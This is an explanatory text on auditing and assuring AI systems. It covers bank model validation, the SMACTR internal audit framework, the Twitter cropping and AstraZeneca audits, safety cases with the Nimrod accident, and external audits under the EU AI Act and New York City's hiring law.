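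A bank could get some of the missing evidence about refused applicants by lending to a random sample of those it would otherwise have narrowly refused. Suppose the model gives 400 such people each a 6% chance of default, so the bank expects 24 defaults, but only 8 occur. If the bank's ordinary loans from the same year defaulted about as often as predicted, the economy probably doesn't explain the gap, and the model is probably too harsh on these applicants. The bank loses money when these borrowers default, so it may not run the experiment unless a regulator or its board asks.

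These conditions are weaker outside banking. The benefits agency saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim, so it has no financial reason to look for such errors. A company that releases a general-purpose chatbot can have independent staff test it, but a chatbot's answer is seldom followed by an outcome as clear as a loan default, so someone first has to decide what a good answer is.

### Validating a model the bank cannot inspect

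Banks buy many of their models, and suppliers often keep the code, data and method secret. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies nevertheless treat validation of purchased models as an important part of managing model risk. A bank can learn a good deal about a model without seeing how it works inside.

A validator checking a supplier's model can start with the supplier's account of its purpose, design, development data and performance. She can then run the model on several thousand of the bank's own past loan applications and compare the predictions with what happened. She needs to know that the supplier did not train the model on the same loans, because it might then score well by having memorized their outcomes.

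She can also build a simple model and read the files on which it and the purchased model disagree most. She can change one detail of an application at a time to see which details affect the purchased model's prediction. If moving an applicant to another postcode raises the predicted risk from 2% to 6%, the supplier should have to explain why. Outcomes analysis after the purchase requires only the predictions and a record of which borrowers defaulted, so it works as well on a secret model as on an open one.

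These tests cover only the cases the validator tried and the version she was given, so the contract should give the bank notice of updates and time to test them, as with the benefits agency's summary tool. If the supplier refuses, the bank can use the model only for small loans, have staff review the applications it rejects, or buy a different one. Several small banks could share the cost of a validator. Regulators are rewriting their supplier guidance, which Bowman called vague. They published a proposal in September, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) shows they were still taking comments in November.

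The benefits agency could also have tested its tool without access to the language model, by counting how many of the tool's summaries of old files mentioned an important report on the files' last pages. But the AI company had not told the agency about the March update, so a validator would have had to repeat the test every week to catch the fault.

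## Internal audit of AI development

An internal auditor at the AI company might have caught the fault before the March update went out by asking which customers used the model on long documents and whether any test covered that use. Raji and colleagues designed a procedure for internal auditors that combines hazard analysis from aviation, design files from medical device makers, and financial companies' audits of their own controls. They call it SMACTR, after its stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

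The audit takes place during development, so the company can still change or abandon the product before it harms anyone. Raji and colleagues want the process to be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". A bank's internal auditors, its third line of defense, mostly check whether other people did their work, but SMACTR auditors also test the product themselves.

### The five stages

The audit measures a product against principles the company has already declared. Some of the links to principles in this table come from the paper's examples.

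| Stage | Who does what | Main documents | Principles served |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scoping** | The product team states its requirements and principles. Auditors examine what the product is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review, social impact assessment | All of them, since auditors establish which are at stake |
| **Mapping** | Auditors interview staff, record who did what and begin an FMEA | Stakeholder map, interview notes, list of possible failures | Accountability, safety |
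| **Artifact collection** | The product team supplies its records. Auditors check what is missing | Checklist, datasheets, model cards | Transparency, accountability |
| **Testing** | Auditors try to make the system fail and rate each risk by likelihood and severity | Test results, risk chart | Fairness, privacy |
| **Reflection** | Auditors compare the results with the principles, then plan repairs with the engineers | Mitigation plan, design history file, summary report | Any principle the tests showed to be at risk |

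Developers often can't see their own assumptions, so Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review. The interviews help because one engineer may choose a dataset and another a model design, each for good reasons, and only someone who talks to both will notice that the choices don't fit together.

The algorithmic design history file collects or references the documents from every stage so that later readers can reconstruct the main decisions. Raji and colleagues intend it to show that the team followed the company's principles and that the product's benefits outweigh its risks. The auditors then condense it into their report. An FDA inspector can demand a medical device maker's design history file, but usually no outsider can demand the algorithmic version, so its value depends on who inside the company reads it.

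### A photo booth and a child-abuse screening tool

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an imaginary consultancy with two clients. One client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. The other wants a tool that screens for child abuse, like those some American child welfare agencies have used. The consultancy's principles are transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy.

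In the scoping stage, the booth looks almost harmless because the worst outcome is an annoyed or excluded customer, whereas an error by the screening tool could contribute to a child's death or the break-up of a family.

During mapping, the auditors list how each product could fail. The booth may not respond to some autistic people, or to people from cultures with different customs about smiling in photographs. The screening tool may raise false alarms, which overwhelm staff and can separate families that might have recovered. It may also miss a child who is then injured or killed.

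The documents collected next show that the booth's training data, a set of celebrity photographs called CelebA, is unbalanced. About 78% of the people in it are 45 or younger. Raji and colleagues give the skin tones as 14.2% lighter and 85.8% darker, but these figures are probably swapped, since most of the celebrities appear to have light skin. Either way, the detector learned from six times as many faces of one group as of the other. The model card also includes a warning that someone might mistake a smile for happiness. The paper describes no such documents for the screening tool. Auditors of that tool would need to know whose records it learned from, because families who rely on public services leave more official records than families who pay for private help.

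In the testing stage of the fictional audits, the auditors show the smile detector faces chosen to confuse it and find that it works less well for underrepresented groups. They run the screening tool on varied profiles, changing details that correlate with race or income to see whether its predictions change. Both products also pose privacy risks, because the smile detector processes faces and the screening tool processes data about children.

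After reflection, the consultancy can approve the booth if it retrains the detector on more varied faces, treats a smile as a pose rather than an emotion, tells customers how it stores their photographs, and leaves the smile trigger off until a customer agrees to it. The consultancy may have to delay the screening tool for further inquiry, or it may cancel the tool.

The photo booth can go ahead because its faults can be fixed, and a customer whose smile it misses can take the picture another way. Better data would improve the screening tool too, but someone would still have to choose between two serious harms: missing children in danger and investigating families whose children are safe. Suppose 200 of 10,000 reported children are in grave danger, and the tool flags 180 of them along with 980 children who are not. A more sensitive setting might flag 190 of the endangered children and 1,960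 of the others. It would find ten more children in danger but send investigators to the families of 980 more who are safe. Engineers cannot decide in a mitigation plan whether that trade-off is right, and the auditors may conclude that nobody should build the tool.

Raji and colleagues invented the clients, results and decisions in both cases, so the cases explain how a SMACTR audit would proceed but don't test whether real auditors would find these problems or whether a company would act on the findings. A real consultancy would lose a fee by cancelling the screening tool.

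### Auditors and their employer

Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and that an audit can become a way to protect its reputation. They advise auditors to be mindful of their own biases and the organisation's, but that does little to protect an auditor whose manager wants the product launched. They also offer a better safeguard, which is for auditors to follow a fixed, published procedure so that skipped steps are easy to see. They cite surveys in which a fixed method was among the most effective ways to get companies to respect tax audits and pay in full. That evidence may not apply to internal audits, because tax auditors work for the government, which can impose penalties.

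They also say that employees have better access, and argue that internal audit should be only one part of a larger system of checks. This is convincing, particularly because hiring an outside firm doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, warn that managers may press internal auditors to withhold bad findings before a scheduled release, and that external auditors who depend on the company for income have a similar incentive. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites cases in other fields where auditors were compromised because the organisation they audited chose, paid or employed them.

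Other industries usually protect internal audit by having its head report to the board instead of to the managers responsible for the product. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examine how companies that build the most capable models could do this. They favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, which would let the company limit who sees its most sensitive information. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already expects signatories to assign responsibility for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate. However, a board dominated by the company's founders may be no more willing than the managers to delay a product.

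Somebody must also be able to act on the findings. Under SMACTR, auditors identify the decision-makers early, seek their support and present the results to them, but cannot stop a release themselves. This limit is sensible because an auditor who approves products becomes partly responsible for them and is no longer well placed to criticise them. A company could still require any executive who releases a product against the auditors' advice to record the reason in the design history file and send a copy to the board.

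### How much inequality is acceptable

Suppose the booth's camera recognises 97% of smiles on lighter-skinned faces and 91% on darker-skinned ones. SMACTR does not specify whether a gap of six percentage points is small enough. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk and that people working on AI ethics could develop similar standards. Until such standards exist, the company has to set its own limit. It should do so during scoping, because a team that has already seen the six-point gap could set the limit at seven.

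Twitter's staff audited a model that the company used to crop photo previews. The model predicted which part of a photograph people would look at first, and Twitter centred the preview there. In September 2020, users complained that the previews favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that it had tested the model before launch, using 200 pairs of faces for each comparison, and had found no racial or gender bias.

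Twitter employees then ran a larger analysis, which Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) describe in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They joined randomly chosen photographs of people from different groups and recorded whom the model picked. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that white people were favored over Black people by four percentage points from an even split, so the model picked them about 54% of the time. The difference was seven points among women and two among men.

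The test before launch was probably too small to find this. With 200 pairs and no real preference, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

so a result has to be about seven points away from 50% to be statistically significant. If the true figure was 54%, the test had only about one chance in five of detecting it. About 1,200 pairs would have raised that to four in five. An auditor who reads "no bias found" should therefore ask how large a bias the test could have detected.

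Yee and colleagues recommended removing the automatic crop rather than setting an acceptable gap, because even a perfectly equal split would leave people unable to choose how they appeared. This avoids having to set a threshold, but it only works where a company can do without the model. A bank that stopped using its lending model, for example, would still have to decide who gets a loan.

### Did the audit change the product?

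In October 2020, before its employees had finished the larger analysis, Twitter announced that it would rely less on automatic cropping. In March 2021 it began testing a display that showed standard photographs in full, and by the time it published the findings in May it had given the display to everyone. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) attributes the change largely to publicity about the tests that users ran themselves. The employees' findings may have strengthened the case for the new display, but Twitter might well have introduced it without them.

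The arrangement also depended on the employer's goodwill. Twitter laid off its whole ethical AI team in November 2022, according to VentureBeat's *Why Meta and Twitter's AI and ML layoffs matter*. Two of the three people who wrote up the cropping audit were on that team in 2021.

Evidence from other companies is scarce. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 publications on audits that examine how AI systems work with other components and their surroundings. Nearly two-thirds proposed or discussed a method instead of applying an existing one. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* reports that researchers have adapted SMACTR for medicine. This shows that they found the framework useful, but not that it makes products safer.

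### AstraZeneca's ethics-based audit

The most detailed account of a company audit covers the drug maker AstraZeneca, which published principles for data and AI in November 2020 and commissioned an audit against them a year later. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the company for 12 months. They sat in on its preparations and on meetings with the auditors, read working documents and interviewed 18 people.

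AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the audit, but an outside professional services firm carried it out. The firm reviewed how the company governed AI and then examined selected projects in depth, through interviews and documents. It did not test any models or inspect their code or data. Even so, the audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, slightly more than a year of full-time work for one person.

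Much of the difficulty was organisational. Staff could not agree on what counted as AI. One manager insisted that their team did only "large scale analytics" with standard statistical techniques. AstraZeneca solved this by listing examples. The rules excluded ordinary statistical tests but covered an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial. The company still had no complete inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on its business areas to identify projects for the in-depth reviews. This is a serious weakness because a department can put forward its tidiest project, and auditors cannot review systems they don't know about.

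Systems from suppliers caused another problem. When the auditors asked about the training data for one of them, an employee answered, "I don't know to be honest", and said the supplier had not given access to it. Mökander and Floridi conclude that companies should apply the same ethical criteria to systems they buy as to systems they build, because managers could otherwise outsource their riskiest projects.

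The audit affected how people worked. Managers discussed the principles with their teams because they knew the auditors were coming, and business areas set up procedures to demonstrate compliance. This is the effect Bovens expects when people know they will have to explain themselves. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, describes a similar case, in which the possibility that compliance teams or regulators would audit the records encouraged staff to follow a practice. But people can come to treat preparing for the audit as the goal. One AstraZeneca employee felt the need to remind colleagues that they were not doing all this "because of the audit".

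None of this shows that AstraZeneca's AI systems became fairer or safer. Mökander and Floridi say they did not try to measure effects on the systems, and the audit included no technical tests that would have provided measurements to compare. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, though the university administered it and the two are open about the audit's limits in their article.

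*Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022), which company staff co-wrote, describes the main purpose of performance measures as starting debates about ethics that inform design. Such debates are useful, but a board also needs to know whether any design changed. The simplest evidence would be a dated finding, the engineers' response and the same test repeated on the new version. To find out whether the audit caused the improvement, a company with many projects could audit a randomly chosen half first, then have testers who don't know which projects were audited compare them all.

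### When products change faster than auditors work

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. AstraZeneca's audit took 98 days, so an audit of that length would take most of the time between releases. An audit of a single model could be shorter, since AstraZeneca's covered a whole company, but it would also need the technical tests that AstraZeneca's left out.

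Raji and colleagues reply that slowness is deliberate when the stakes are high. They add that auditors can help engineers reconstruct missing documents, and that the audit profession is studying faster, more iterative methods. Lupo and colleagues object that SMACTR still produces a one-time report, so an auditor would have to repeat the review, the tests and the expert judgement after every relevant change.

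Companies could reduce the problem by auditing things that change less often. Gomez and colleagues expect the results of a model audit to go out of date quickly, as developers alter the model and users find ways around its safeguards. Audits of access controls and monitoring should stay current for longer, and audits of who can approve or stop a release should stay current longest. An auditor who checked whether the AI company always tested updates on its customers' main tasks could have prevented the March failure without examining the new model. The researchers inferred this ranking from other literature, not from results at audited companies. They also found little evidence that assurance at leading AI companies extends beyond model evaluations and security certificates to the organisation as a whole.

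AI agents also make internal audits harder because they write code faster than people can read it. Bodkin and colleagues compared code changes in public AI projects from early 2024 with those from the second quarter of 2026. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. This may mean that reviewers understand less, or that they leave simple errors to automatic checks. Company code may also differ from public code.

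One proposal is for auditors to test whether developers understand the work they are responsible for. At short notice, the developers would explain its design, behaviour and results in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, without using an AI assistant to answer. They would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody fully can. If a quarter of all contributions would fail this test, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance.

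A failed audit would pause every release that depends on the work until the team repaired the gap in its understanding. SMACTR auditors have no power to pause releases, though here too the pause would depend on the company's own engineering leaders to enforce it. No company has tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot in which the company would respond to the findings without binding itself to restrict development or use, so the pilot would not test whether the company would delay a release.

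## Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. An internal audit can give a company's board a long list of findings and test results, but someone still has to decide whether they justify releasing the product. An assurance case sets out the reasoning for that decision.

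A checklist shows that a team did the required tasks, and test results show how the system performed, but neither explains why that is enough. *Safety cases for digital health innovations* (Sujan and Habli, 2021) compares a safety case to the discussion section of a research paper, which explains what the results mean and where they fall short. Suppose a tool summarises hospital letters for family doctors and gets 98% of them right. That score might justify using the tool if the doctors also read the letters, but not if they stop reading them.

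### Origins in safety regulation

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. Offshore oil and gas companies followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. Under older, prescriptive regulation, the regulator lists the precautions and companies take them. This works for familiar technology, but the list goes out of date when technology changes quickly. With safety cases, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to argue that it has met that goal, usually by showing that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Aviation's software standards, by contrast, mostly prescribe a development process.

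The method therefore needs someone able to reject a bad argument. Sujan and Habli cited an Australian report that lists five conditions for success: an established way of managing hazards, a legal duty to make the case to a regulator, a competent and independent regulator, workforce involvement, and a general duty of care. They judged that most health systems did not meet these conditions. Most AI companies don't either, since few have to convince a regulator before releasing a product.

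### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that the case is meant to support, such as "doctors catch most of the serious errors". Evidence, such as the results of a trial, supports the claim, and the argument explains why it does. The context defines the terms and the setting. An assumption is a statement accepted as true without support in the case.

Many engineers draw these parts in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The main claim, or goal, goes in a rectangle at the top. A parallelogram below it holds the strategy for dividing the claim into smaller ones. The smaller claims go in more rectangles, and each line of argument ends in a circle that refers to a piece of evidence. Context goes in rounded boxes at the side, and assumptions go in ovals marked "A". A small diamond under a claim means that it still needs support.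 A reader can quickly find a claim with nothing under it, but still has to judge whether the evidence in a circle supports the claim above it.

### A case for a hospital-letter summariser

Suppose a group of medical practices receives 50,000 hospital letters a year and plans to have an AI tool draft a summary of each one. A doctor would check each summary before it enters the patient's record. The main claim of the assurance case is that the tool is acceptable for use with this review. The context for the claim is the local hospitals, the current version of the model, and a screen that lets the doctor open the letter beside the summary. The practices define "acceptable" as no more than 250 summaries a year with a serious error after review. Secretaries write the summaries now, and about 320 a year enter the record with a serious error.

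| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Few draft summaries contain a serious error** | Two doctors compared 1,000 summaries with the letters and found serious errors in 20 | The sample included no letters longer than two pages |
| **Doctors catch most of the serious errors** | In a trial, doctors caught 85 of 100 errors that testers had planted | Usage logs show that doctors open only one letter in ten |
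| **The practices will notice if the tool gets worse** | Staff recheck 200 random summaries a month and investigate if eight have serious errors | The supplier changed the model in March and staff did no checks until June |

The argument is that if 2% of drafts contain a serious error and doctors miss 15% of these, 0.3% of summaries still have one after review. That is 150 a year, which is within the limit.

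The usage logs would defeat this argument. A doctor can't tell that a summary leaves out a change of medicine without opening the letter. If doctors catch errors only in the letters they open, about 915 serious errors a year will get through. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses "rebutting defeater" to mean a reason to believe that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater only gives a reason to doubt the claim. The missing long letters are an undercutting defeater, because the tool might summarise them well.

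The third sub-claim is weaker than it looks, even without a defeater. If the error rate doubled to 4%, staff would find an average of eight serious errors in 200 summaries, so they would have only slightly more than an even chance of reaching their threshold in any one month.

### How doubt accumulates

The summariser's case depends on at least five premises. The test letters are typical, the two doctors graded them correctly, the planted errors resemble real ones, doctors review as carefully as they did in the trial, and the model has not changed. Suppose the practices are 95% sure of each. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is

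0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so there is almost a one in four chance that at least one is false. With ten such premises, the chance that all are true falls to 60%. A false premise doesn't prove that the tool is unacceptable, but it leaves the argument without part of its support.

The premises may not be independent. If the testers took all their letters from one hospital, the same bad sample could spoil both the error count and the trial of planted errors. The chance that all five premises are true is between 75%, if the doubts never overlap, and 95%, if they overlap completely, so 77% can be too pessimistic. Overlapping doubts are a more serious problem where one check is meant to catch another's mistakes, as with the airport's debris detector and driver. For example, a letter full of abbreviations may confuse both the model and a tired doctor.

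The 95% figure is usually a guess. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods for measuring confidence, and only two had used one on a real system. Some interviewees said "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". The calculation is more useful as a warning against long chains of fairly safe premises than as a score to show a regulator.

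### York's method for machine learning

The University of York's AMLAS method adapts safety cases to machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes its six stages. The development team first establishes what the larger system needs from the machine learning component. It then turns those needs into requirements for the model, specifies and checks the data, trains the model, verifies it, and tests it inside the larger system. The team fills in a template argument at the end of each stage, so it builds the safety case along with the product. If a check fails, the team may have to return to an earlier stage.

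The second stage turns vague needs into testable requirements. For example, a self-driving car may need to identify pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing. One resulting requirement is that the box the model draws around a pedestrian must be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. In medicine, the requirements depend partly on how closely a clinician checks the output. Hawkins and colleagues want teams to account for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. This bias threatens the summariser's second sub-claim.

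*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied AMLAS to a model that detects pedestrians for an emergency braking system. The method produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, which is a lot of work for one component, and the system ran only in a simulator. AMLAS also takes the larger system's safety requirements as given, so if those are wrong, the car can be unsafe even when the AMLAS case has no flaws. The method was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release. A team building a summariser on a rented language model could complete the first two and last two stages, but probably couldn't see the training data or influence the training.

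### Cases for ethical claims

Researchers at York and the Alan Turing Institute have extended the method beyond safety. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a template for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable. Its sub-claims follow the four principles of medical ethics that Mittelstadt discussed, with transparency supporting them. Under the template, a use is acceptable if nobody it affects could reasonably object to it. The justice claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imaginary robot taxi service.

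Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, focus on the step from evidence to ethical claim. A team that shows its model satisfies a particular measure of fairness also has to justify choosing that measure. In their example, the justification is that a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose the measure after deliberation.

Evidence can't settle every claim of this kind. Suppose the secretaries' summaries have serious errors in 4% of cases for most patients and 5% for those with several illnesses. The summariser lowers these rates to 1.5% and 3.5%. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them has grown from one percentage point to two. More testing would measure the gap more precisely without showing whether it is fair. Minutes of a consultation would show who accepted the gap, but a patient who wasn't there could still reasonably object.

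Burr and Leslie reply that an ethical case should always remain open to challenge. This is a good answer if the people affected can read the case and someone has to respond to them. If a company keeps its case private, it appears to have deliberated, but the people affected can't challenge its reasoning.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, so the accident is the hardest example for defenders of safety cases to answer.

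Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and wrote its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalled that the manufacturers spent four years on the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds for it. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base took no part, and very few knew the case existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

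Confirmation bias helps to explain this. The main claim of a safety case is that the system is safe, so its writers start with that conclusion and look for support. The people working on the Nimrod's case already assumed it was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Paperwork had also replaced analysis. Haddon-Cave said that outside consultants often wrote military safety cases without practical knowledge of the equipment, and that long documents helped to justify their invoices. Auditors tended to check the process instead of the content. Haddon-Cave had also seen GSN drawings that were yards long, and warned of "false comfort in complexity".

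The inquiry nevertheless concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, according to the extract in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. This judgement was made with hindsight, but it is plausible because fuel close to very hot pipes is an obvious hazard. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, rename them "risk cases", make them short, and have the armed forces write them with the people who operate and maintain the equipment.

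### Trying to defeat the argument

Practitioners' main answer to confirmation bias is to search deliberately for defeaters. Twelve of the 19 people whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed had done this. One had produced safety cases for each release of a product, and the first systematic search for defeaters revealed about 25 problems that the team had not seen before, about 12 of which had no easy fix. This is one person's recollection, but it is an example of the method finding problems that ordinary case-writing had missed.

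However, nobody knows when to stop looking for defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) holds that a case is incomplete until the team has refuted every potential defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. A hurried team can meet that standard by identifying very few defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, because teams describe them inconsistently and reviewers find them hard to check. The record would at least show reviewers which defeaters the team considered.

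Independent reviewers can raise doubts that a case's authors missed. All 19 interviewees used some kind of review, though one worried that people relied on it too much. The Nimrod justifies that worry. *The Nimrod Review*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extract from the inquiry's report, shows that the aircraft's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Reviewers need the same competence and influence as a bank's model validators. For the summariser, the practices could ask a doctor who had no part in buying the tool to spend a day trying to prove it unsafe.

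### Keeping a case up to date

Even a good assurance case goes out of date when the system changes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that traditional cases assume a fairly stable product, stable evidence, and changes that people manage. AI agents can undermine all three assumptions because they may rewrite code quickly and select or summarise the evidence about it.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a template for systems that keep changing. A team using it states the scope of each version, compares it with the previous one, and sets alert thresholds for its performance in use. The team also dates each piece of evidence and links it to the version it came from. If the summariser's supplier changed the model, the 2% error rate would no longer count as evidence, and the practices could go back to using their secretaries until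 they had tested the new version. They could use the dates and links to identify out-of-date evidence, but they would still have to judge whether the new evidence justified using the tool.

Software can do some of this quickly. Lupo and colleagues' system arranges claims in a tree, and it updated 1,000 separate verdicts in 1.62 seconds, within a limit of five seconds. If evidence is missing, an organisation's policy determines whether the system blocks a software change or allows it as a recorded exception. The experiment used stored evidence and measured only speed, so it didn't test whether the verdicts were right. Such a program also can't detect a missing premise. It could keep approving the summariser for months after doctors had stopped opening the letters, unless someone had connected it to the usage logs.

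### Whether cases improve decisions

Sujan and Habli found no conclusive evidence that safety cases improve outcomes. The disasters that safety cases are meant to prevent are rare, so a difference is hard to detect, and industries use them in very different ways. In 2010 the FDA began recommending safety cases for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the body, after many incident reports. By 2021 nobody had evaluated the effect on patients.

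The best study of the method in hospitals, *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023), found mixed results. The researchers followed nine British hospital sites that wrote safety cases for parts of their care, such as prescribing, conducted 143 interviews and analysed 13 cases. The hospital teams found hazards that staff had overlooked, typically about 22 per case, and one team found 99 ways its process could fail. But no team could make an unambiguous claim, backed by a strong argument, that its process was safe.

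That was probably an honest result, and it gave hospital boards useful information. One team told its board outright that its processes were unsafe. But boards couldn't solve some of the problems, such as staff shortages, and some leaders hesitated to spend money on preventing predicted harms when other failures were already hurting patients. The hospitals also had no regulator expecting the cases. The study couldn't determine whether patients became safer.

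Diemert and colleagues asked about the narrower activity of checking how much confidence a case deserves. Seventeen of the 19 interviewees said these checks had helped their projects, but only six had used the results to support a decision to deploy a system. The researchers recruited from their own professional networks, and people who build assurance cases for a living are likely to think well of them.

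A direct experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give one group of managers a file of test results for a system with a known flaw, give another group the same results arranged as an assurance case, and count how many in each group approved the system. Hospitals could then test the effect on patients, because adverse events in healthcare are common enough to analyse statistically, as Sujan and Habli point out.

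## External audit

An external auditor comes from outside the organisation that built or uses the system. The medical practices could hire a firm to check their letter summariser, a regulator could inspect it, or journalists could test it with invented letters.

An external audit needs four things before it can help hold anyone accountable. The auditor needs to be independent, so that she neither gains from a good verdict nor suffers from a bad one. She needs access to anything that could reveal a fault, which for the summariser includes the usage logs as well as the summaries. She also needs criteria that specify what counts as a failure, and failures need to have consequences.

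### Assessors, hired auditors and investigators

Some conformity assessments, the EU's legal checks on products before sale, require an outside assessor. The maker hires a notified body, a company or institute that a national authority has approved for this work. In a commissioned audit, an organisation hires an auditor by choice or because a law requires it. Researchers and journalists can also investigate a system without asking its owner.

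| | Independence | Access | Criteria | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment by a notified body** | Approved by a public authority but paid by the maker | Design documents, test data and sometimes the model | The law and technical standards | The maker can't sell the product without a certificate |
| **Commissioned audit** | Usually chosen and paid by the audited organisation | Whatever the contract or law grants | Set by law or agreed with the client | Often left to the client |
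| **Investigation** | No contract with the organisation | Mostly public products and records | Chosen by the investigators | Bad publicity, and sometimes legal action |

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) calls a hired firm an internal auditor because it has a contract with the company it examines. Most people would call the firm external, but the contract affects its independence.

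Investigators are freer, but their criteria are easier to dispute. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica obtained risk scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in a Florida county. The scores came from COMPAS, a program used to predict who would reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. Its maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't be equal on both measures. More data could not settle the dispute because there was no agreed standard for which measure mattered.

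### Which systems need an outside assessor in the EU

Under the AI Act, providers can assess most high-risk systems themselves, including those used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. The EU said it initially limited the role of professional certifiers because they had experience with product safety but not with the different risks these systems pose.

Biometric systems are the main exception, including those that identify people remotely, sort them by sensitive traits or recognise their emotions. A provider can assess such a system itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the alternative specifications that the European Commission can issue. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor, called a notified body. Unless the missing standards arrive before the postponed duties begin, providers will need a notified body.

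In Europe, AI that is a regulated product, or part of one, counts as high-risk only if product law already requires an outside assessment. That assessment then covers the AI too. An outside assessor would normally review software that checks moles for cancer, but not software that rejects job applications.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City requires an outside audit for some of the hiring tools that European providers can assess themselves. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to assess applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city.

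The audit's main result is the impact ratio. Under the DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool passes 80 of 400 women and 120 of 400 men. The selection rates are 20% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is

0.20 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.67

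The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women.

American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and DCWP's guidance *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the law requires no specific action whatever the result. The employer can publish its ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, unless another anti-discrimination law forbids it.

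There are reasonable arguments against making 0.8 a pass mark. If the tool had passed 10 of 50 women and 15 of 50 men, the ratio would again be 0.67, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. With 400 women and 400 men and the same selection rates, that falls to about one time in 1,000. The ratio also depends on how many people the tool passes. Selection rates of 80% and 90% are ten percentage points apart, just like 20% and 30%, but they give a ratio of 0.89. And the ratio doesn't show whether the rejected applicants could have done the job. These are good reasons to investigate further before banning a tool, but Local Law 144 requires neither the investigation nor the ban.

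An auditor may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose ten employers each have equal numbers of male and female applicants, and all ten select 30% of the men. Nine also select 30% of the women, but the tenth selects only 15%. The pooled rate for women is 28.5%, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.95. Because the tenth employer contributed its data, it can rely on this audit even though its own ratio is 0.5.

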